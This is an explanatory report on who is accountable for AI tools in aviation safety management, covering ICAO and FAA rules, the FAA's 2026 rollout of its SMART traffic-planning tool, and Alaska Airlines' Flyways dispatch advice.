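# Executive accountability for AI tools in aviation operations

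## Who answers for safety in an aviation organisation

Aviation law makes one named person answer for the safety of an organisation's operations. International and US rules call this person the accountable executive, while the European Union and India use accountable manager. This person is usually the chief executive. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now suggest routes to airline dispatchers, forecast the failure of aircraft parts and search safety reports. Buying such a tool does not transfer the duty to the software or to the company that sells it, but it makes the duty harder to carry out, because the accountable executive must answer for recommendations they never see, from programs that few people in the organisation can explain.

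### The accountable executive

National rules are based on Annex 19, the safety management standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the newest text, which is due to apply from 26 November 2026. Each organisation it covers must identify an accountable executive who, "irrespective of other functions", is accountable for an effective safety management system (SMS), the set of policies, risk assessments, checks and training the organisation uses to manage safety. The standard covers international airlines, maintenance firms, manufacturers, air traffic services and certified airports, and the amendment adds certified heliports and operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. Annex 19 sets obligations for governments, so it binds an airline only through the law of the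 airline's own country. A government whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO of the difference.

In the United States, that law is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015) with amendments to August 2026. According to the final rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Part 5 applied until 2024 only to air carriers operating under Part 121, the rules for scheduled airlines and other large carriers. The FAA then extended it to smaller operators and much of the manufacturing industry.

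| Organisation | Duty and deadline |
|---|---|
| Part 121 airlines that already had an accepted SMS | Revise it by 28 May 2025 |
| Commuter and charter operators (Part 135) and commercial air tour operators | Put an SMS in place and declare compliance by 28 May 2027 |
| Manufacturers that hold, or hold a licence to, the design approval of the product they build | File a plan by 28 November 2024 and implement the SMS by 28 May 2027 |
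| Design holders that already licensed another firm to build the product in May 2024 | The same two dates |

New applicants for an airline, charter or air tour authorisation must also develop and implement an SMS. Other organisations can adopt one voluntarily and ask the FAA to acknowledge it, as the agency's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024) describes. Part 5 does not list air traffic control, which the FAA provides itself under its own SMS, so the head of a US air traffic programme is not an accountable executive as Part 5 defines the term.

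Under Part 5, the accountable executive must be the final authority over the operations, control the money and staff they require, and retain "ultimate responsibility" for their safety performance. A head of safety who has to ask another department for funds does not qualify, nor does a chief information officer simply by running the AI programme. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) adds that final authority over operations includes the authority to stop them, which matters a great deal once a tool is in daily use.

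Under European air operations rules, the accountable manager must have the authority to ensure that the operator can finance all its activities and carry them out as the rules require. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the accountable manager need not be the chief executive, but the regulator should then make sure that this person has direct access to the chief executive and the necessary funding for air operations. Without that check, a company could give the title to someone who cannot pay for a fix.

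A note to ICAO's Annex 19 defines an accountability as an obligation that its holder may not delegate, and responsibilities as functions and activities that the holder may delegate. ICAO's manual lists examples of what the accountable executive must keep, including ensuring that safety policies are appropriate and that staff know them, allocating the necessary resources, and setting the limits of acceptable risk. One paragraph of the manual rules out delegating "decisions regarding safety risks", but shortly afterwards ICAO permits a lower-level manager to accept risks up to a certain level and pass larger ones upward. The two passages are consistent if the accountable executive sets the limits and managers decide within them. For an AI tool, this means that somebody has to decide in advance which level of manager may approve it. Otherwise a department can introduce one simply because it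 has the budget to buy it.

Executives seem to accept that they are accountable for safety. *Keeping the aviation industry safe*, a white paper from the EU-funded research programme Future Sky Safety, draws on interviews with 16 senior people at airlines, airports, air traffic organisations, regulators and research bodies. The researchers approached these organisations in 2015. The interviewers heard the phrase "I am the accountable one" several times, and none of the 16 spoke of relying only on dashboards or performance figures. One airline executive described using the data to spot issues, then going to the base captain to find the cause, "because it's only numbers". These are the leaders' own accounts, which the researchers wanted to compare with the views of middle managers and front-line staff. The habit of checking figures with staff is still useful for AI, since a new tool's output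 tends to reach executives as another figure on a screen.

### Where a new tool enters the safety management system

An SMS has four parts, which Annex 19 and Part 5 name in nearly the same words. Safety policy, signed by the accountable executive, sets the objectives and states who is accountable for what. Safety risk management means describing a system, finding its hazards and controlling the risk. Safety assurance means continually checking that the controls work, through monitoring, audits, investigations and confidential reports from staff. Safety promotion is training and communication.

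Part 5's risk management rules require a risk assessment for every new system, every revision of an existing system and every new operational procedure, and have no separate process for AI. Suppose an airline wants to use a program that predicts, from sensor readings, how many more flights a valve will last. The airline must first describe the program's purpose, operating environment and procedures, the people and equipment it needs, and its interfaces with other systems, such as the maintenance records and the supplier's servers. From this, the safety staff identify hazards. The program may pass a valve that is about to fail, the data feed may stop without anyone noticing, or engineers may inspect less carefully because they trust the prediction. For each hazard, the staff estimate how severe and how likely its effect would be, and propose controls, such as keeping the old fixed-interval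 inspection for the first year. Before putting a control in place, they must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with it.

The next step is risk acceptance, in which a named official signs a decision that the remaining risk of a change is tolerable. Part 5 requires the organisation to identify which levels of management may make that decision. After launch, the valve program moves into safety assurance. The accountable executive takes part in safety performance reviews, and if these find a new hazard or an ineffective control, the organisation must repeat the risk management process.

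Annex 19 leads to the same result through safety assurance, where ICAO lists "management of change", a process for identifying changes that may affect risk and managing their effects. Aviation authorities have a weaker obligation when they change how they work, for example by adopting an AI tool for oversight, because the 2025 amendment only recommends that governments manage such changes at State level.

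A company can do all this only on paper. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reports that members of its committee had come across organisations that implemented an SMS in strict accordance with FAA criteria, including data collection, but showed no visible evidence of using it to change anything. EASA, in its answers to common questions, warns against treating risk management as the only element an SMS needs. A company that carefully assessed the valve program but filed the assessment away on launch day would meet only one of the four requirements.

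### Accountability, responsibility, authority and liability

People use these four words loosely, but the distinctions between them become clear once something goes wrong. The legal texts do not always help. Under Part 5, the accountable executive retains "ultimate responsibility", where ICAO would write "accountability".

Suppose an AI program predicts that a valve will last another 400 flights, an engineer accepts the prediction and postpones the replacement, and the valve fails in the air. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. The engineer was responsible for checking the prediction before acting on it, and a maintenance manager for making sure the program received correct data. Authority is the power to make, change or stop a decision. The engineer had authority to replace the valve anyway, if company procedure allowed it, and the accountable executive had authority to withdraw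 the program from use. Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome. It lies with the accountable executive, who never saw the valve or the prediction but has to explain why the airline let the program influence this decision, what evidence supported its use, and whether the engineer had the time and training to disagree with the prediction.

Liability is exposure to legal penalties or claims for compensation, and it need not fall on whoever holds the other three. The airline may owe compensation while its accountable executive owes nothing personally. A prosecutor may charge the engineer. The supplier may have to pay under its contract, and company directors have a separate duty of oversight under company law. Courts and regulators decide liability afterwards under national law, but an organisation can assign responsibility and authority before it switches the tool on. Trouble is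 most likely when someone has responsibility without authority, for example when a company tells an engineer to check every prediction but requires a manager's approval to override one.

Under the EASA rules, an operator that buys a product or service must consider its safety hazards within its own management system. Under the guidance, the operator keeps ultimate responsibility for what outside organisations provide, even though the supplier of an AI program usually understands it better than the airline does. EASA lists flight planning, performance calculations and dispatch among the services that operators may contract out, and AI suppliers now sell in these areas. ICAO goes further in its manual, stating that an organisation may have to answer for the safety performance of an outside supplier even when that supplier is not required to run an SMS.

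### Three kinds of tool

How much an accountable executive needs to ask about a tool depends first on what the tool does. Some tools analyse past data. The National Academies describe an early example, an algorithm called sequenceMiner that NASA researchers demonstrated in 2008. It processed the sequence of buttons that pilots pressed on thousands of flights, learned what a normal sequence looked like and flagged the abnormal ones. On one flagged flight, the pilot pressed the autopilot switch many times at 16 minutes, 4 minutes and 1 minute before landing. A specialist reviewed the case and confirmed that the pilot had been confused about which mode the automation was in, a problem that had no screening criteria. An error in a tool like this wastes an analyst's time or leaves a hazard undiscovered, but it does not directly alter a flight.

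Other tools recommend actions. Since 2021, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used Flyways, a program from Airspace Intelligence that proposes route changes for them to accept or reject. Tools that analyse and tools that recommend are both decision support, because a person still decides. The safety of a recommending tool depends heavily on human review, in which a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to miss what it does not flag, weakens that check.

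A third group of AI tools acts on its own. At Hong Kong International Airport, for example, driverless tractors have towed baggage since 2019. Because nobody reviews each movement beforehand, safety has to come from the tractors' design, limits on where and when they run, and a means of stopping them.

European regulators have proposed a finer scale, but even under the rough division, a common problem is that a tool can change category without any change to its software. If dispatchers approve every route within a few seconds, a tool that the airline assessed as only recommending routes is in practice making the decision, and the original risk assessment no longer describes the operation.

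### Approving a learned model

Many of these tools contain a learned model, which makes approving them different from approving conventional software. Programmers write conventional software to a specification, so a reviewer can take each requirement, find the code that implements it and test it. The software does not wear out or physically break, and the National Academies note that it "continues doing exactly what it is programmed to do". It therefore causes harm mainly when somebody uses it outside the context its designers intended, or when the specification is wrong or incomplete.

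Nobody writes the rule that a learned model uses to tell a healthy valve from a failing one. Developers collect examples, perhaps years of sensor readings from valves that failed and valves that did not, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. If the developers then freeze the model, it can be as repeatable as any other program, although language models often give different answers to the same question. But the person approving the model has no written rule to compare it with. A proposal to ICAO's Assembly, reproduced in *Top 10 risks affecting aviation* (2025), lists oversight and accountability among the new challenges, particularly where AI "operates on probabilistic or opaque logic".

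The evidence for a learned model is mostly statistical, and a single accuracy figure can mislead. If 50 valves in 10,000 checks are about to fail, a model that classifies every valve as healthy is right 99.5% of the time but misses all 50. An executive can learn almost nothing about safety from that accuracy figure, and needs the rates of missed failures and false alarms separately.

The figures also hold only for conditions like those in the examples. A model trained on aircraft in northern Europe may do worse on the same type in the Gulf, where heat and dust wear parts differently. Validation is the evidence that a tool does what the organisation needs in the place and conditions where it will be used, so it has to come from the airline's own operation as well as from the supplier. Performance can also decline after approval as routes, fleets or sensors change while the model stays the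 same, which engineers call drift. Retraining on newer data may correct drift, but it can also change the model's answers in cases that nobody meant to change, so an organisation should treat a retrained model as a revised system under Part 5 and assess it again.

### Why failures without AI belong in the evidence

Regulators and courts have rarely had to judge an aviation leader over an AI tool. Their decisions about leaders' handling of conventional software, staffing and planning are the best available guide to how they would treat a failure involving AI. Three of the cases that follow are of this kind: IndiGo's crew scheduling breakdown in December 2025, the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, and the lawsuit against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX. In the fourth, the collision near Washington in January 2025, AI played no part in the accident and was used only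 afterwards, to analyse safety data. What leaders knew and what they had the power to change matters in all four cases, and an investigator would ask the same about the valve.

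## SMART: the US air traffic planning tool introduced in 2026

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is a planning tool that the FAA began using in September 2026. It forecasts where air traffic will exceed the capacity of an airport or a stretch of airspace, and recommends different routes and departure times to avoid congestion. Air Space Intelligence supplies SMART and also makes Flyways, a program Alaska Airlines uses for dispatch. FAA staff review each SMART recommendation before it affects a flight, which makes SMART a decision-support tool.

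The FAA extended SMART from the Washington area to the whole country seven weeks after first using it, and members of Congress have questioned whether the agency had the evidence to justify the expansion. The FAA publishes a detailed manual on how its air traffic staff must assess changes to the system, so outsiders can compare the rollout with the agency's own rules, as far as the public record allows.

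### How a forecast becomes a changed route

The FAA already balances traffic against capacity at its Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. According to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's press release on the SMART contract, controllers often have to check many screens and spreadsheets because weather, airport capacity and other data are in different systems. The agency is replacing the Command Center's traffic software with a platform called Flow Management Data and Services, and SMART is an enhancement within it.

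SMART is a cloud-based system that combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It uses them to predict traffic flows hours, days or weeks ahead and to look for places where demand will exceed capacity. For example, if it forecasts that storms will close part of the airspace west of Washington at 5 p.m., when 40 flights are scheduled to cross it, it may recommend that some of them take a route further south or leave 20 minutes earlier.

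People then handle the recommendation in three steps, according to the FAA's 10 November statement, reported in AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward scheduling recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Three reviews are better than one only if each reviewer can see something the others cannot. The local manager probably adds the most, because they know which positions are short of staff that afternoon.

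The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. Controllers, not SMART, keep aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* points out that the tool's purpose is to cut delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, reports that it uses predictive AI and machine learning rather than generative AI. Some of the lawmakers' fears, such as that SMART might "hallucinate" safety information, therefore fit other kinds of AI better. A forecasting model is more likely to fail by producing a plausible but wrong forecast.

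A wrong forecast could still affect safety indirectly. If SMART sends 15 flights through a gap between storms and the gap closes, those flights arrive together in airspace whose controllers had not planned for them. The controllers then have more work and less time to keep the aircraft separated. An assessment of SMART has to cover that chain of events as well as the software.

### From contract to nationwide use

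Before choosing a supplier, the FAA challenged Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence each to build a digital twin of the national airspace, a computer model that reproduces its behavior. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told an industry conference on 28 May that all three represented the airspace "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). That figure describes how well the models reproduce traffic, and executives should not take it as the share of SMART's advice that is good. A model can reproduce an ordinary day accurately and still recommend a poor route in a storm.

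On 22 June the FAA announced that Air Space Intelligence had won the 12-year, $875 million contract, as Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reported. Daleo reported in the magazine *Flying* that an FAA adviser expected the first demonstration to focus on airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in August that the FAA would complete the rollout in stages by spring 2027, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026).

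Limited use began on 21 September around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. "We slow roll this," Duffy said at the demonstration that FedScoop covered. The choice of region immediately drew criticism because a collision near Reagan National had killed 67 people in January 2025. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who had been sceptical, found a conversation with Bedford reassuring on some points.

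On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked Duffy and Bedford for documents and a pause in the tool's use, in a letter that Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026) published. They understood the Washington launch to begin a 90-day evaluation that would finish before any nationwide use. They asked which official had formally decided to put SMART into service, whether the Transportation Department had directed the launch date, whether anyone had signed a risk assessment, and which measures would be used to judge the evaluation's success. They also asked whether the department had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI under a White House budget office memorandum, a classification that would require testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training.

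Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments and performance standards for both SMART and its underlying platform, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 10 November, day 50 of the 90, the FAA expanded the tool to all 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic between airports.

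On 13 November, three days after the expansion of SMART, the FAA halted flights nationwide for four hours, the longest such stop since September 2001. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026), the FAA ruled out SMART as the cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) summarises the explanation Bedford later gave Congress. He said a contractor's technician in Arkansas was installing a router, after a first attempt had failed, when the network became unstable and a flood of messages overloaded old copper lines. AI played no part in his account, but the episode shows how far a fault can spread from equipment that is not considered an air traffic control tool.

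A second letter came on 24 November from 24 House Democrats, who wrote that they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it. They asked for the validation data and the FAA's plan to keep traffic moving if the software fails, both by 30 November. MeriTalk's account of the House hearing on 1 December mentions no written reply, but Bedford answered some of the questions in person.

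### The FAA's case and the objections

Bedford mainly argued at the hearing that SMART is separate from the systems in control towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep their authority over separation. If SMART stopped working, they would still have their radar, radios and procedures. The FAA had also embedded a safety officer in the project. Bedford said the agency had expanded the tool because people in the industry had asked to test it on routes outside the capital region, and that it was now validating the tool with airlines to help them choose better routes for their flight plans. Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights to Reagan National to divert, and said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find a way around it.

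There is a reasonable case for moving quickly, since keeping the old process has its own risks, and diversions and last-minute changes also create work for controllers and crews. Officials told Davis that the expansion followed phased operational testing, employee training and assessments, and that local facilities can reject any recommendation. Airline chief executives have praised the project. Scott Kirby of United Airlines said it could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

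These arguments support one another less than they first appear to. Industry requests show demand for the tool, but an airline that saves fuel on a reroute does not have to manage the extra traffic in the sector its flight enters. The airlines' enthusiasm also had limits. The lawmakers' October letter cited a Politico report in which industry officials described SMART as not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia had asked Bedford for benchmarks. An embedded safety officer is not a benchmark, and according to MeriTalk, Bedford's answer to Johnson did not identify any.

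The argument that SMART is separate from controllers' equipment is much stronger, but it applies best to sudden failures. Controllers still have everything they had before if SMART goes down, but bad advice that passes all three reviews affects the traffic they handle. Even the FAA fact sheet, which says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated, adds that SMART helps them do it. The tool is therefore meant to influence their workload.

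Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, objected on other grounds. In prepared remarks for the hearing, he argued that if SMART left controllers' procedures unchanged, aviation labour groups should be confirming it, but that they were telling the committee the opposite.

### Consulting the people who handle the traffic

In a statement quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not comment on its effect on members. The union did not call the tool unsafe. Dave Riley, a former controller quoted in the same report, expected SMART to be "another tool in the toolbox" and doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

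If a union cannot say whether a tool is safe, that is still a problem for the person who approved it. Controllers know things that a national risk assessment will miss, such as which sector becomes difficult when two flows merge, or how often a supervisor has to cover a position. According to the October letter, several sources said that front-line staff had learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all. This account is second-hand and conflicts with the officials' statement that employees received training before the expansion. Both could be true if the FAA trained the specialists who operate SMART but not the controllers who receive the traffic.

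The lawmakers also asked whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, and how such overrides are recorded. This matters because the person who accepts a reroute is not the person handling the aircraft, and only one of them has authority over the recommendation.

Their November letter cited reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of deployment, according to AVweb. Those reports remain unproven, but a leader would have to investigate them before relying on any safety figures. The FAA depends on staff to report problems, partly through a confidential programme for controllers. If employees believe that criticising SMART will hurt their careers, the agency can infer very little about the tool from a lack of complaints.

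### When a change needs a risk assessment

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (July 2026) applies to the Air Traffic Organization, the FAA branch that runs air traffic control. Whoever proposes a change must first decide whether it "pertains to, or could affect" the safe provision of air traffic management or of communication, navigation and surveillance services. Changes that cannot affect safety, such as editorial corrections to a document, need no assessment.

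Any other change needs at least a written description of the system and a reasoned judgement about whether the change could introduce hazards or increase existing risk. If it clearly could not, a manager signs a short document giving the reasons. More complex changes go to a panel of experts and affected staff, who work through five phases, from describing the system to treating the risk. The manual lists changes that commonly need this fuller process, including trials and prototypes that are live in the airspace and not covered by an existing order, new systems used in air traffic control, and directives that add new capabilities to decision support tools.

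SMART seems to belong on that list, because the definition covers air traffic management as a whole, which includes recommending new routes for live flights. The FAA could argue that a planning layer outside the controllers' systems does not belong, but even then, somebody should have written down why the tool could not increase risk and obtained signatures for that conclusion. SMART also does not qualify for the simplified process for local changes. Under the manual, a change is national if it affects multiple facilities across the country or results from decisions by Cabinet-level officials.

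The manual warns that it is difficult for national assessments to cover hazards specific to one facility. Even after national approval, a facility that finds additional hazards, or cannot meet the national safety requirements, must do its own assessment and have the risk accepted locally before the change takes effect. With 22 centres joining on the same day, this could be a lot of work. The manual also includes union representatives among the people who should help identify hazards, even in the simplified local process. If the union's statement about SMART is complete, it is hard to see how the FAA met that expectation.

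### Who may accept the risk

The panel rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. Severity has five levels, from minimal to catastrophic, where catastrophic means an accident with at least one death. The manual's examples for weather equipment are relevant to a tool that forecasts storms. In them, a failure to detect bad weather can count as "major", the middle level, while a false warning has minimal or no effect on safety.

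The result is a high, medium or low risk, and the rules for accepting it depend on the level:

- Nobody may accept a high risk. The change cannot go ahead until safety measures bring the risk down to medium or low, and if a hazard started out as high, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, a separate FAA office that oversees the Air Traffic Organization, must approve those measures.
- A medium risk is acceptable, though the manual recommends reducing it further. A management official from the affected organisation signs for it, and the FAA must monitor it afterwards.
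- A low risk is acceptable without restriction. It still needs a signature and a monitoring plan with at least one target.

The level of management that can accept the risk also depends on how widely the change applies. Officials can accept the risk of a national change at national level, and a director may delegate a signature only to a deputy director. Nobody outside the Air Traffic Organization can accept risk on its behalf, so neither a Transportation Secretary who announces a launch date nor a supplier who vouches for its software can provide the signature the manual requires. The manual also distinguishes the official who accepts the risk from the one who only confirms that a panel followed the process, and an embedded safety officer is not automatically either of them.

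Expanding SMART to more centres could change its risk level even if the software stays the same. Under the manual, a hazard with catastrophic effects is high risk, however improbable, if a single fault could cause it by disabling several components at once, such as a software bug shared by backup computers. SMART is unlikely to be classified this way because controllers can intervene before bad advice leads to a collision. But 22 centres now receive advice from the same software and data streams, so one corrupted weather feed could mislead all of them at once. This could not happen when only the Washington area used the tool.

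### How the FAA sets monitoring targets

An official who accepts a risk relies on a prediction of how much of it will remain once the safety measures are in place. Monitoring tests that prediction. The panel sets measurable safety performance targets, and the official approves them with the rest of the assessment before the change takes effect.

The FAA manual advises against using the worst possible outcome as a target. Collisions are so rare that staff would learn almost nothing from a count of zero, so the panel should choose less severe events that happen often enough to measure. The data behind the original risk analysis serve as the baseline. If nobody collects the necessary data, starting to collect them becomes a safety requirement. The plan must also state how often and for how long staff will check the results, and how they will detect harm to neighbouring systems. Detecting such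 harm is important for SMART because a reroute moves traffic from one sector to another.

The length of monitoring depends on the hazard. It may be short when the hazard is unfamiliarity with a new procedure, but can last several years for new rules on how closely aircraft may fly. If the results are worse than predicted, the official who accepted the risk must either accept the higher level of risk, with new signatures, or reconvene the panel. The change becomes part of the operational system only after monitoring confirms the prediction.

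The public record on SMART covers only part of this:

| What the manual requires | What is public about SMART |
|---|---|
| A description of the change and its possible hazards | The FAA fact sheet describes the tool and its benefits but lists no hazards |
| A signed assessment before use | Lawmakers requested it on 9 October. In their letter of 24 November they wrote that they had received no substantive proof of validation |
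| A named official who accepts the remaining risk | MeriTalk reports an embedded safety officer but no signatory |
| Targets that the official approves in advance | Bedford identified no specific benchmarks when Johnson asked for them |
| Monitoring results against a baseline | The FAA reported 180 reroutes and average savings. Infobae found no baseline and no acceptance rate |

Outsiders have only the FAA's assurances and one set of results, but that doesn't prove the agency skipped a step. Its manual requires staff to file assessments in an internal tracking system, not to publish them, so a complete, signed file on SMART may exist. If it does, the agency could answer most of the lawmakers' questions by releasing it.

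### What 180 reroutes can show

According to an FAA statement reported by AVweb, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes by 10 November. The rerouted flights arrived an average of 10 minutes sooner and burned just under 80 gallons less fuel each. The savings totaled about 30 hours of flying time and 14,000 gallons in 50 days. The agency did not say what it had compared the flights with, so outsiders cannot check these figures.

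It also did not report how many reroutes had caused problems. Suppose the answer is none. A simple calculation, the rule of three, shows how much reassurance a clean record offers. Let p be the chance that any one reroute causes harm, and assume that the chance is the same each time and that the reroutes are independent of one another. The probability that 180 reroutes in a row cause no harm is then (1 − p)^180. The largest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run satisfies

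(1 − p)^180 = 0.05

which gives p of about 0.0165. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for any reasonably large number of trials n the answer is close to 3/n. Here 3/180 is 1.7%, or one reroute in 60. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence range. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 180 clean reroutes cannot by themselves rule out a rate just under 1.7%.

The FAA manual's likelihood scale shows how weak that limit is. Its top category, "frequent", starts at one occurrence in 1,000, so the limit lies about 17 times above the threshold. The rule of three also gives the number of clean reroutes that would be necessary to rule out each category:

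| To show a rate below | Category ruled out | Clean reroutes needed | Time at the pace of the first 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Frequent | 3,000 | About 2.3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | Probable | 300,000 | About 228 years |
| 1 in 10 million | Remote | 30 million | About 23,000 years |

Nationwide use will speed up the count, but not enough to reach the lower rows. The manual prescribes counting by hours for new systems, but this helps only a little. Fifty days of continuous operation is 1,200 hours, and 3/1,200 is 0.25%, still in the "frequent" range.

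The calculation also makes the tool look better than the evidence justifies. One storm may affect dozens of flights, and if SMART's forecast was right for one of them, it was probably right for the rest. If the 180 flights came from only 20 separate weather events, the effective number of trials might be nearer 20, and the limit nearer 15%. The flights all date from one autumn, when the tool was operating in a limited mode around Washington, so they provide little evidence about winter in Chicago or summer thunderstorms over Florida. The reroutes might also have harmed flights outside the 180, such as those already in the sector that received the extra traffic. Every one of the 180 had passed human review, so the figure applies to the tool and its reviewers together and cannot show what would happen if reviewers began to approve recommendations by habit.

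A leader could reasonably conclude from this clean record that the tool had no gross defect, because if one reroute in 20 caused harm, the chance of seeing 180 harmless reroutes in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. That would justify continuing a limited trial in which controllers can still catch mistakes, but not claiming that the risk is low. The manual tells staff to challenge the idea that something will not happen because it has not happened yet.

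The FAA would get better evidence from the human checks. A serious error has to get past the Washington specialists, the Command Center, a local manager and finally a controller before it can hurt anyone. To rely on that argument, the agency would need to know how often local managers reject recommendations and whether controllers can handle the traffic when a forecast is wrong. Infobae, citing the magazine *Airways*, noted that the FAA had not said how often facilities accept the advice. The agency would also need to know why managers reject recommendations, because an acceptance rate near 100% could mean excellent recommendations or careless reviewers.

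### Criteria before expansion

Small trials become much more useful when the organisation measures minor problems and decides in advance how many it will tolerate. Suppose the FAA had counted how often staff had to reverse a reroute after accepting it, and knew that the rate under the old process was 5%. At that rate, it would expect about nine reversals in 180 SMART reroutes. If the true rate had doubled, it would expect about 18, which would be unlikely to occur by chance at the old rate. The 180 flights can therefore show whether the tool is making the work harder, even though they provide almost no evidence about collisions.

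It matters whether an organisation defines success before it sees the results, because almost any result can look like success afterwards. An average saving of 10 minutes sounds good, but nobody outside the FAA knows whether the agency would have stopped if the saving had been five minutes, or two. If the agency had published a threshold in September, expansion on day 50 might have been easy to defend. Ending a trial early can be justified if the rules for doing so are set before it begins.

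Before each expansion of a tool like SMART, a leader could require a minimum number of bad-weather days, a limit on reversed reroutes and overloaded sectors, and a written opinion from controllers in the sectors that received the traffic. The leader could also require a rehearsed outage to prove that the fallback (the prepared way of working when the tool is unavailable or in doubt) works. One named official would then decide whether the results met these conditions and sign for the next group of centres.

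Bedford's point about validating the tool with airlines on more routes matters because evidence from Washington cannot establish that SMART works in Denver. The FAA could have gathered much of the missing evidence through parallel running, in which all 22 centres receive recommendations without acting on them and analysts compare the advice with the actual weather and traffic. This would test the forecasts in local conditions without moving any aircraft, though it could not show how staff behave when they rely on the tool. The original 90 days end on 20 December 2026. Figures for the full period, with a baseline, the rejected recommendations and the problems controllers reported, would support a much firmer judgement than the 180 reroutes do.

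## Airline dispatch: AI route advice and the people who check it

Alaska Airlines adopted Flyways, a route tool, about five years before the FAA began using SMART. Flyways advises dispatchers, the certificated staff on the ground who plan each flight and follow its progress. Under US law, the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for releasing the flight. The airline and the supplier both cite the dispatcher's review when they explain why the tool needed no approval of its own. That review is effective only if dispatchers notice bad advice, and Alaska's public figures cover fuel, time and acceptance of the tool's advice, but not how often dispatchers catch its mistakes.

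### What the dispatcher sees

Alaska Airlines operates about 1,500 flights on a typical day. Dispatchers near Seattle-Tacoma airport guide most of them, each using up to five screens (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, NPR). Kwon reported in *Aerospace America* that before Flyways, about 100 dispatchers each typically routed some 20 flights and switched between as many as 19 browser tabs to check winds, storms and military airspace, and that some of the FAA's information came only as strings of text.

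Flyways puts this information on one moving map and predicts how weather and traffic will develop over the next eight hours or more. Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool* describes how dispatchers used it in 2021. A couple of hours before departure, the dispatcher studied the conditions and chose a preferred route. Flyways ran its own analysis, which also covered how each possible route would affect Alaska's other flights. If it found a more efficient route, it alerted the dispatcher, who could accept or ignore the suggestion. On a flight from Seattle to New York, for example, it might suggest a path around a storm over Minnesota and an arrival route predicted to be less crowded.

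A dispatcher who liked the suggestion copied it into Jeppesen, the flight-planning system that Alaska already used and the FAA had approved. Pasha Saleh, then Alaska's flight operations strategy director, told Skift (2021) that this meant the airline needed no new regulatory approval, because Flyways was "just a decision-support tool" and dispatchers could work without it. The supplier's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, made the same argument to Kwon.

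That may well be right about product approval, but Part 5 still requires the airline to assess the risk. Saleh's second point also needs testing from time to time. Dispatchers who planned with 19 tabs in 2019 could go back to them, but someone who joined the airline in 2024 may never have worked that way. The fallback exists only if the airline trains people to use it.

When a dispatcher rejects a route, Flyways prompts them for a reason, such as doubts about the weather, and the answer helps train the model. Kwon reports that the developers filter some of this data so that the program does not simply copy its users. Acceptances are harder to interpret. If a busy dispatcher accepts a mediocre route without much thought, the model may be trained as if the route were good.

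### Fuel saved and advice accepted

Nearly all the performance figures come from Alaska Airlines. Alaska Business Magazine's *Alaska Airlines Partners with Airspace Intelligence to Optimize Air Traffic Flow* (2021) reported the trial results, and Fortune (2021) added the average time saved. The airline published figures for 2023 when it renewed the contract. Rose reported the newest figures, also the airline's own, in August 2026.

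| Period | What Alaska reported | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month trial from mid-2020 | A better route for 64% of mainline flights, 32% of recommendations accepted, 480,000 gallons saved | Alaska Business Magazine |
| Same trial | 5.3 minutes saved per flight, on a small part of the schedule | Fortune |
| 2021 | Dispatchers take the advice "about half the time" | Travel Weekly |
| January to September 2022 | 2.7 minutes saved per flight | Kwon |
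| 2023 | Suggestions for an average of 55% of flights, over 1.2 million gallons saved | Alaska Airlines |
| 2026 | Roughly 1 million gallons saved a year | Rose |

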